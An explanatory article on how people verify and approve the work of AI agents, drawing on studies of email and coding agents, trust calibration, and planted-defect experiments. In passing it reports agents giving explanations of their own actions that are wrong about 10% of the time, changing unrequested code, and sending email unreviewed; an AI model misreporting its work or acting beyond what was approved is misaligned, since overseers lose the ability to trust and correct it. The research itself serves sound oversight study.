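# How people check the work of AI agents: trust, verification and the special case of email

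## What does it mean to check an AI agent's work?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing the web, editing files or sending email, rather than only answering questions. Most agents in use in 2026 pair a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a folder of documents. A person describes what they want done, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out. Checking its work means finding out whether those steps and their results are correct and acceptable to the person who asked.

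Two large consumer products of this kind appeared in September 2026. Meta released Muse first. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, and it keeps working after its user has closed the app. Three weeks later OpenAI released Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that browse, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In December, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, after first limiting them to a $100 plan. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

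Delegating an action to an AI agent differs from asking a chatbot a question, as email shows. A chatbot helps someone draft the wording. An agent could in theory take in a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it without further help, as Ortutay (2026) explained for the Associated Press in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it, whereas an agent's action has effects as soon as the agent takes it. The person delegating must therefore judge whether the agent should have acted at all, as well as whether its work is correct. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that OpenAI's chief executive compared using a dot to delegating work to an engineer or a chief of staff. The comparison is fair up to a point, since nobody watches a chief of staff write every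 letter, but somebody still has to decide which letters to read before they are sent.

### Four moments at which a person can check

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to have an agent email a professor about an unclear requirement in a group project. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. The agent had to find the relevant facts in meeting notes and project files, then write and send the message. This task gives a person four chances to check the agent's work. They correspond closely to the features of Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a browser, which Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used for their experiments in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*.

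A user can first check an agent's work when it presents a plan. Before doing anything, the agent can list the steps it intends to take: open the notes from the last meeting, find the unresolved requirement, look up the professor's address, write the email and send it. Magentic-UI lets the user edit such a list. If a student wanted to ask how the professor will grade the project, but the plan is to request an extension, the student can correct it in a few seconds. But a plan contains none of the email's wording and few of its facts, so most of the mistakes that could appear in the message have not been made yet.

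The student can next check the agent's steps as it takes them, which depends on the trace, the record an agent shows of its plan, steps, reasons and screenshots. Magentic-UI shows the trace on one side of the screen and a live view of the browser on the other, and the user can take over the browser at any point. A student who was watching might see the agent open the notes from March when the group settled the question in April. But somebody has to be watching, and eight of the twelve people in the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, largely because it was slow. Muse encourages the same habit because it can keep working after its user closes the app.

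Then there is the draft. The agent has written the message and has not yet sent it. If it stops here and asks the student to look, it has reached a checkpoint, meaning a point in a task at which the agent stops and the user is asked to check. Sending an email is an externally visible action: its result reaches someone other than the user. The draft is the last version of the work that only the student can see, and it is also where the actual words first become available for reading. (OpenClaw, in the student study, sent the message without showing it first.)

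Reading the draft may still not be enough. Suppose the email is courteous and well organised, but gives an outdated submission date that the agent took from the March notes. The student would have to compare the date with the April notes to find the error. This is a silent defect, an error with no outward sign that only a targeted check reveals. By contrast, anyone who reads the email will probably notice a misspelt name.

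After the agent has finished, the student can still check the copy in the sent folder, the agent's own summary of what it did, and eventually the professor's reply. Muse also keeps what Meta describes as a complete audit trail of the agent's past and planned actions, which a user can consult at this stage. How useful a late check is depends on the task. The student could still correct a mistake in a timetable, but could only follow up a mistake in a sent email with an apology.

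### Verification and approval

Checking can mean verification or approval, which are easily confused. Verification is examining an agent's output or action to find out whether it is correct and acceptable. Approval is giving permission before an agent takes an action, whether or not the person examines the content. Either can happen without the other. A student might approve a draft by pressing "send" without reading it, or verify an email they never approved by reading the sent copy the next morning. Pochampally and colleagues asked about the two separately in their questionnaire, with one item on wanting the agent to ask before acting and another on wanting to check the result by hand.

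Products often combine checking an agent's work and giving it permission in one screen. When OpenAI let Dots buy things in November 2026, users were to review the items, see the total, choose a card and confirm with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. The scan establishes who gave permission, but not whether that person compared the items with what they had wanted.

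A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Residual uncertainty is the chance of error that remains after a check has found nothing wrong. Let *e* be the share of the agent's emails that contain an error, and *d* the share of those errors that a reader catches. Assume, to keep things simple, that the reader never objects to a good email. Then the chance that an email contains an error after it has passed the check is

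*e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*).

As an invented example, if one email in ten is wrong and the reader catches six errors in ten, the formula gives a risk of 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%, which is less than half the original 10%. If the reader approves without reading, *d* is zero and the risk stays at 10%. In practice, *d* is the quantity that matters, and nobody can infer it from the number of times a person clicked "approve". It also varies with the kind of error, since a reader may catch nearly every misspelt name but hardly any wrong dates.

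### Trust, reliance and error rates

Researchers distinguish trusting an agent from relying on it, although people use the terms interchangeably in everyday speech. The distinction mostly follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation involving uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on an agent's output. Lee and See drew on social psychology to describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Trust is an attitude, so other factors can intervene before a person acts. For example, people may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

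How much people trust an agent doesn't always match how carefully they check its work. A student who doubts the agent may send its email unchecked because the deadline is at midnight. Another who thinks highly of it may still read every line because the professor receiving the email is about to write them a letter of recommendation. Overreliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong. Because this is a behavior rather than an attitude, even someone who claims to be deeply suspicious of AI can overrely on it.

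A trust rating is a user's answer, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, to a question about how far they trust the agent. An error rate is the share of the agent's outputs or actions that are wrong by a stated standard. The rate depends on that standard. An agent might fail on one email in ten if only false statements count as errors, but on three in ten if a tone too familiar for a professor counts as well. Whatever the standard, a trust rating of 4 does not translate into a percentage, so a researcher cannot say that it is too high for an agent with a 10% error rate. To make that comparison, the researcher has to ask something more definite, such as how many of the next hundred emails will be free of mistakes. A user who answers 98 when the true figure is 90 is overconfident by eight points.

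Calibration is the match between how confident a person is in an agent's work and how often that work is right. Lee and See used the word for the fit between trust and a machine's capabilities, calling trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. They distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If an agent gets 1 in 100 file searches wrong and 1 in 5 emails wrong, a user who rates their trust in it at 4 out of 5 for both tasks has poor resolution, which an average across the two tasks would hide.

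### Where the concepts come from

Most of this vocabulary is older than language models. It grew out of research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control systems, and Parasuraman and Riley set out its best-known terms in 1997. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". They argued that disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which become more frequent when designers ignore how rare the alarm's target is. If one reading in a thousand shows a fault and the alarm sounds wrongly on one healthy reading in a hundred, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every true one, and some will start to ignore the alarm. Their third term, "abuse", describes designers and managers automating whatever they can and leaving people with the rest. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, took it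 as established that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, how well people monitor a machine depends on how busy they are, how reliable and consistent the machine is, and how noticeably it displays its state. A machine that nearly always works gives its operator little reason to keep looking, so the operator is less likely to notice when it fails. Lee and See gave the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See contrasted this with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. They concluded that designers should aim for appropriate trust, which in some cases means less trust.

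None of this is evidence about Dots or Muse. The operators in the older literature mostly supervised one machine with one job, and many were trained for it. A personal agent may search files and write to a professor on the same day, for someone with no training, and its mistakes are written in fluent prose. The older research provides concepts and some reasonable hypotheses, but only studies of email agents can establish whether people watch them the way a crew watches a navigation system.

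### How researchers measure checking

Those studies measure checking in three ways, and results that seem to conflict have sometimes measured different things.

Self-report is the easiest measure to collect. Researchers ask people how far they trust the agent, whether they would want to approve its actions, or how often they check. Pochampally and colleagues asked seven such questions after every task, each answered on a 1 to 5 scale. They wrote the questions themselves because they found no existing questionnaire that dealt with individual actions. Such answers are the only direct evidence of what people want, but they don't show what people do. A student who reports a strong need to verify the email may never open the meeting notes. People also misremember how carefully they read, and answers to a single question are sensitive to its wording.

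Logging what people do avoids relying on their memory. Software can record whether the student opened the draft, how long it stayed on the screen, whether they edited it, whether they went back to the source files, and what they clicked at the end. But a log doesn't record why they did these things. If a draft was open for forty seconds, the student may have been reading it closely or talking on the phone. The log also misses checks made away from the screen, such as comparing the date with a printed timetable, and it can make a student who scrolls to the bottom out of habit look diligent. Logs can show whether the checking did any good only if somebody also knows which drafts were wrong.

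To measure how many errors people catch, researchers give them work in which the errors are already known, either because the researchers planted them or because they worked out the right answers beforehand. Of the measures, only this one gives the *d* in the formula above. A sound design includes plenty of correct work, since otherwise a participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used this method in their later studies, where participants saw a task that the agent had already finished and decided whether its answer was right. The researchers also recorded how long people took and how confident they were, because someone can be more confident in a judgement without being more accurate.

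Detection tests also have weaknesses. People who know they are looking for errors probably look harder than they would when busy with other messages, so a laboratory figure for *d* may well be too high. The errors in a test may also differ in kind or frequency from those the agent makes in ordinary use. Finally, the tests need a fixed standard of correctness, which participants do not always follow. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, people changed their minds about what counted as correct while the agent was working, and the researchers adjusted the scoring to match. One participant noticed an error in a list of tuna appetizers that the agent had collected from a recipe site, but decided the list was good enough.

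## How do people decide whether to check?

Checking takes time, and a good agent gets most of its work right. Someone who delegates fifty small jobs a week and checks every one thoroughly might as well do many of them themselves. So people check some of the work and let the rest through. A short calculation gives a standard for that choice, which we can compare with what people say they do.

### When a single check pays

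Take *e*, the error rate, and *d*, the share of errors that a check catches, from the earlier formula. Let *L* be the loss that the user avoids by finding the error in time, and *c* the cost of the check, both in minutes. A user who skips the check can expect to lose *e* × *L* on average. A user who makes it spends *c* and can still expect to lose *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because some errors get past. The check therefore pays when

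*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its meeting summaries, a quick read catches 40% of those mistakes, and a missed mistake takes 60 minutes to repair. Reading a summary then saves at most 0.05 × 0.4 × 60 = 1.2 minutes of repair on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If the repair would take 300 minutes, perhaps because colleagues will start work from the summary straight away, reading it saves up to six minutes on average.

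Both answers may look low because *e* × *d* is only 0.02 here, which means that the user finds something in one read out of fifty. It is hard to keep checking when you so rarely find anything, even when checking is worth the time.

The rule also implies that a check with no chance of finding the error wastes time, however much is at stake. Rereading the student's email three times leaves *d* close to zero, because the outdated date is a silent defect. A large *L* justifies spending more time only on checks that could reveal the mistake.

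This simplification ignores false alarms, in which a user "corrects" something that was right, and it measures embarrassment in minutes. Users also don't know the four numbers. They only have impressions of them, and can misjudge any of them.

### Mazes, effort and money

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed the cost-benefit account of overreliance that the rule above simplifies. Researchers had often attributed overreliance to cognitive bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people choose, often unconsciously, between engaging with a task and relying on the AI, depending on the effort involved and the reward for being right. For example, they noted that people rarely accept a suggested automatic reply to an important email to their boss.

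Five studies tested this idea by asking 731 online participants to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies.

Participants accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions when the mazes were bigger and checking took more work. In some conditions the AI highlighted its proposed path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighting reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, with 50 squares to a side, but made no clear difference on the smaller ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow, and participants who got them accepted about as many wrong answers as those who got no explanation. In another version the path turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the mistake easy to see. Nobody who saw that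 version accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw it.

The researchers also varied the reward. They gave 114 people the largest mazes and paid them one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents.

These experiments are good evidence that effort and reward can change how carefully people check, but they are weaker evidence about email. Participants in the bonus study knew exactly what a right answer was worth and could settle whether the AI was right by tracing the path. A student reading an agent's message to a professor doesn't know exactly what getting it right is worth and has no equally conclusive way to check it. The researchers also tried to exclude the influence of trust by telling participants nothing about the AI's accuracy and giving no feedback during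 the main task. This makes the effects of effort and money easier to see, but it doesn't show how large they are compared with the effect of trust.

### Stakes and time pressure

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from asking people. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey about hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that language models sometimes produce. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 192 people completed the survey, almost all of them living in Germany or Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the information they receive, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do.

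Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so they were optimistic to consider their results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds. The survey was also about answers from ChatGPT, and people may treat an agent's actions differently. The reasons participants gave are probably more useful than the percentages.

A quarter of them said they decided based on the consequences of a mistake. One came close to stating the rule. This person was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have a large impact, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they knew too little to judge it. Another trusted ChatGPT "100%" when it was acceptable to be wrong, but only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. An answer does not become less accurate when more depends on it, so this participant seems to have combined *e* and *L* into a single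 feeling and called it trust. If many people do this, a low trust rating may reflect the importance of the task rather than the agent's poor performance.

Several participants decided whether to check an answer by how it struck them. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct," one wrote. This takes little effort and catches some errors, but it makes people less likely to find mistakes that don't look odd.

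*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reasons from interviews with eight students and four professionals who regularly use generative AI. The researchers held the interviews before designing a controlled coding experiment, and asked about times when people had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. The interviews therefore explain why people skip checks, but not how often they do.

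Stakes came up again. One professional would not directly use the AI's output for a high-value task, though low-stakes work got through more easily. A student described the effect of hurry: "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." A deadline raises *c*, since five minutes of reading are harder to spare at 11.50 p.m. than on a free afternoon, but it does not reduce *e* or *L*. An urgent message may also be important, in which case the user has the most reason to check it when checking is least convenient.

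Some interviewees knew that they were skipping checks. One said it was less "an awareness problem" than "a discipline problem", which suggests that they thought checking was worthwhile but still didn't do it. Another said that when very busy they might not notice at all. Neither case fits easily with the idea that people choose strategically whether to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues allow for unconscious weighing, which could explain the busy interviewee. But if every skipped check can count as an unconscious judgement that checking wasn't worth the effort, no interview could contradict their account. The maze experiments support it better than anything people say about themselves, because the researchers changed the effort and rewards involved and observed how people responded.

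### After a run of good work

The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed also checked less after an agent had repeatedly done well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. This is sensible up to a point, because a good record is evidence that *e* is low, and a low *e* justifies less checking.

The user's record of the agent's work counts any error the user misses as a success. Suppose again that 5% of an agent's jobs contain an error and that the user catches 40% of those errors. The user then notices a problem in only 2% of jobs. The chance of noticing no problem in the first twenty jobs is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three, although on average one of those jobs contains an error. Unless the user discovers the missed errors later, they will think the agent is more reliable than it is. If they then check less carefully, *d* falls and they notice even fewer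 errors.

An obvious failure can make people alert again. One interviewee found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". The interviews could not show whether people stay alert after such a shock or become less careful again once the agent has done well a few more times.

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had met problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant output, 91.5% said they verify what AI tells them, compared with 80.8% of those who had not. People who check more will also discover more bad output, so a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether bad experiences make people check.

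Oyemike and colleagues treat verification as a burden that a poorly suited system places on its users. Mobile data can be expensive, connections unreliable and local reference sources scarce, so looking something up may be harder and more expensive for these users than for an office worker with fast internet. That higher *c* would justify fewer checks, but if a model knows less about their country, a higher *e* would justify more. The great majority still reported checking, which suggests they felt a strong need to.

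Using AI to save time now may also lower *d* for later work. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees worried that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. Someone who can no longer write the code is less likely to spot what is wrong with it.

### The shortcuts developers use

Experienced software developers should be the most likely people to have worked out how to check an agent efficiently. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Sixteen used agents at least several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the habits of one large, well-equipped company probably influenced the results.

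The developers checked some jobs more closely than others. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, partly because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was content to let the agent "just run wild".

Reading the agent's code often took the most effort. There was a lot of it, and developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent a good while working out how the code fitted together. Corrections meant more reading, because the agent might alter other parts of the program when asked to fix one fault, so the developer felt obliged to review everything again.

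To avoid the effort of a full review, the developers had settled on quicker substitutes. Some read the agent's plan and, if it looked right, assumed the agent had followed it and mostly ignored the steps it took. This saves a lot of reading, but it cannot catch a departure from the plan. Another developer in the study estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time.

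Others relied on tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with what it should be. Test results are quick to read, and a failed test shows where to look. A passed test is less informative, because it covers only the cases its writer thought of. Sometimes the agent writes the tests, and if it has misunderstood a requirement, the tests may contain the same mistake. One developer was ready to stop looking at code if the tests were good enough, but insisted that humans review the tests and take full responsibility for them.

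Developers also skimmed summaries of changes, lists of functions or a diagram they had asked the agent to draw. Skimming can reveal that an important file is missing, but it is much less likely to reveal a wrong number in a file.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend habits such as skimming code and relying on test results as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and a simple calculation partly supports this view. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a piece of code has a 5% chance of containing an error that would waste 300 minutes. A full reading finds 80% of errors, so it prevents an average loss of 12 minutes, but it takes 30. Looking at the test results finds half of the errors, so it prevents an average loss of 7.5 minutes and takes only two. If the developer can do only one of the two, the full reading is the better choice only when an error would waste more than about 31 hours.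 Skimming and test results can therefore be enough for much ordinary work, but they become dangerous when someone also relies on them for the rare job where a mistake would waste weeks.

The hardest habit to defend was trusting the agent on unfamiliar work. One developer, asked to review code that used an unknown library, would usually just "have to trust the model". Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". In such cases *c* is high and *d* is low, so the rule favours skipping the check, but the user's ignorance does not make the agent more accurate. The survey participant who checked more when they did not know enough themselves had the better policy, provided there was an outside source to consult. If a developer has no such source, an unfamiliar job with high stakes may need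 a different reviewer.

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing answers helps to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. If they were trained on much of the same data, they may agree on a wrong answer.

Developers also put in effort before the work was finished, splitting large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately and working out plans with the agent before it wrote anything. This takes time at the start, but a small piece is quicker to read and errors in it are easier to find.

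### When the agent signals doubt

An agent could help its user decide whether to check its work by saying when it is unsure. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, studied phrases such as "I'm not sure…" in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that such cues motivate users to verify what the agent tells them, and they also report positive effects on users' experience.

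Trust also varied with how people verified. Users who checked through the agent's own explanation reported less trust in the agent and less reliance on it than users who went to the information sources, though they found the process more seamless. Their lower trust is a little surprising, since a fluent explanation might be expected to reassure people. The explanations may have exposed weak reasoning. If users chose their own method, sceptical people may also have been more inclined to question the agent. Lower reliance is an improvement only where the agent was wrong. A seamless check can also miss errors, because an explanation comes from the same system as the answer and may repeat its mistake. An outside source gives the user something to compare the answer with.

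An agent's warnings help users decide whether to check when the jobs it flags are more likely to be wrong than the rest. Suppose the agent with a 5% error rate flags one job in ten as doubtful, and those jobs contain half of all its errors. A flagged job then has a 25% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one less than 3%. With *d* at 40% and *L* at 60 minutes, the user should spend up to six minutes checking a flagged job and up to about 40 seconds checking any other. If the agent flagged the same number of jobs at random, the limit would be 1.2 minutes for every job, flagged or not, so the warnings wouldn't help the user decide.

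*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) raised the possibility that expressions of uncertainty could increase overreliance by making a system seem more trustworthy than it is. An agent that sometimes expresses doubt may appear honest about its limits, and its user may then assume it is right whenever it expresses none. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues complained that an agent sounded just as confident when it was wrong. In their review of earlier research, though, Dhanorkar and colleagues credit uncertainty expressed in words with reducing overreliance.

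Asisof and colleagues also found that expertise helped users verify efficiently and rely less on wrong output. Users who see a warning still need to know where to look.

### What workers say in surveys

Large surveys have broader samples but less precise questions. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which began in November 2024. According to The New Times' summary, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% are making mistakes in their work because of AI.

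The 66% figure may be compatible with the finding by Ryser and colleagues that only 11% never checked. People who check selectively also rely on unchecked output some of the time, and adding the 51% who did so in Ryser and colleagues' study to the 11% who never checked gives 62%. The samples are too different for the close match to mean much, but the comparison does show that the same habits can produce an alarming headline or a mild one, depending on whether a survey groups selective checkers with people who never check.

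Other surveys also differ on how many people check. Ryser and colleagues cite an index by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. In a survey of more than 1,000 employed American adults by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, 35% said they review AI output rarely or only occasionally, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). "Regularly", "rarely" and "occasionally" mean different things to different people, and none of these figures separates low-stakes unchecked work, such as a shopping list, from high-stakes work, such as a contract.

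Seniority may matter as well. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. People with that level of trust have little reason to check an answer against what they already know, although they could still look it up. Brian Elliott, a co-author of Charter's report, pointed to the pressure on executives to answer many questions quickly. He also thought that AI was better at summaries than at the specific problems that other staff face. If so, the two groups may be judging different kinds of work.

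Peck noted that the survey measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI's advice in important decisions. All of these surveys have this limitation, and there is direct evidence that it matters. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said that they always verified the output, but admitted elsewhere in the same questionnaire to accepting AI summaries uncritically. They were not necessarily lying. They may have thought of verification as checking facts, and did not consider that a summary of their own document could be wrong.

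## When people do check, do they find the errors?

Someone who says they verify everything may still catch very little, and records of ordinary work are a poor guide to how much they miss. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the programmer asked for or meant. They could count an episode only if the programmer objected during the conversation, so their data exclude errors that nobody noticed.

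*Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how freely a coding agent may act, reports a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen of them named subtle bugs that pass review as a concern, more than named any other.

The most detailed evidence on how often people catch such errors comes from Dissanayake and colleagues. After their interviews about skipped checks, they ran an experiment using errors they had planted.

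### Six jobs with a coding agent

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old and all knew some Python, a programming language. Six called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each had six short programming jobs to do, of the sort a gym's booking system might need.

They had to use the agent, which wrote its code straight into the file. They could also read the full requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before they could hand a job over, the code had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

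The researchers decided in advance how good the agent's first attempt would be. In two of each person's six jobs, the code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it failed the checks, and a comment revealed the problem. Participants did one job of each kind in each of two rounds and saw their results after the first round.

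One silent-defect job had no usable result. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the other 71 (39%), but some defects were far easier to catch than others.

| Job | What the silent defect did | Fixed | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Merged "HIIT" with "hiit", then separated them again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
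| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first-listed status instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Left members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The Conflicts defect was a single-character error. The code compared times using "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it treated a class ending at ten and another starting at ten in the same room as one long class.

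### Looking in the right place

Most of the people who missed a defect had looked for one. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 of those 65, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In 40, the participant examined a specific risk that followed from the requirements. In the other two, participants fixed the defect another way, at least one of them by reading the code directly.

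Of the 40 relevant checks, 35 produced evidence that could expose the defect. The other five examined a plausible risk, but the wrong one. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases and did not see what the evidence meant in the other five. They repaired the defect in 26 of the 30, and two fixes made by another route bring the total number of repairs to 28.

Forty-three defects survived. For 29 of them, the participant never ran a check aimed at a particular requirement, and the other 14 got through at a later stage. Participants who ran a relevant check ended up with working code about two-thirds of the time.

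The billing job shows why it matters what a check tests. The code had to work out what each member owed by adding up approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The defective version did not subtract refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. Nor would a test with a cancelled charge, because the code handled those correctly. A test with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 for the same member would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the defective code gives $50. That test takes a few seconds to run, but the tester has to think of checking refunds.

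Billing was the easiest of the six, perhaps because anyone who has returned something to a shop knows what a refund should do. Fewer people know intuitively what should happen when two classes meet at the same time.

One participant, describing the generic approach, said the solution must be correct because it had passed both the test cases and the automatic checks. Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found that the code failed.

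### Confidence, time and skill

After each job, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who had fixed it were only slightly more confident, so confidence was a poor guide to whether the defect had been fixed. The average ratings were 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second.

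Asking "how thoroughly did you check?" would have worked a little better. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they had caught the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. The ratings were mainly useful for comparing the same person's checks. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on average, on the one they caught. But someone who has just found a bug has good reason to feel thorough, so the rating may partly reflect success rather than predict it.

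Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on jobs where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on jobs where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairs, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have caught the rest. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they caught the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, which fits with stopping to read and think. The researchers also tracked eye movements with smart glasses and heart rate with a watch, but neither reliably predicted who would miss a defect.

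More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people handed multi-step tasks to an AI agent made no detectable difference to how well they caught its mistakes.

People who aren't programmers can also be confident in flawed work. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of data visualisation made charts with ChatGPT. The charts had 2.4 design flaws on average, and participants rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5. One participant didn't really trust ChatGPT with complicated graphs, and another said it could get fairly big things wrong, but the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data.

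### What people learn from a failure

Participants in the coding experiment fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round. The clearest improvement was in recognising the defect, which rose from 31% of cases to 54%. Four of the 15 people who had revealing evidence in the first round failed to see what it meant, compared with one of 20 in the second.

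Feedback may explain much of the improvement. After failing a job they thought had gone well, one participant suspected a trap and checked more carefully from then on. Practice with the tasks could also have helped. But people who use agents at work don't usually receive a marked report after every three jobs. Even with the report, average confidence on these jobs fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

The researchers had also expected a visible failure to make people more careful with the next job. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct job came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people vigilant and a single success relaxed them again. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because the second group had only six people.

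The 1 of 11 result also calls for caution because participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round fixed about 39%. If the effect of the failure had simply worn off, the six people should have returned to roughly that level, but they fell to 9%. An agent that recovers from a mistake may be unusually reassuring, but bad luck in a small group could explain much of the drop. The difference between 50% and 39% is based on more people and is probably a better guide to the effect of a visible failure, though this modest gain could also be due to chance.

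### Judging the tests instead of the code

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was willing to stop reading an agent's code if humans took full responsibility for the tests. That plan works only if people can tell a good test from a bad one. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) examined whether they can in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true and raises an error if it is false. A programmer can use one to test a whole function, and it is much shorter than the function.

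The experiment had 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion by a language model about its result. They had to decide whether each assertion was correct. They accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

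The programmers were somewhat better than chance at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones, but they leaned towards accepting. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and about a quarter of the correct ones, whereas someone tossing a coin would have rejected about half of each.

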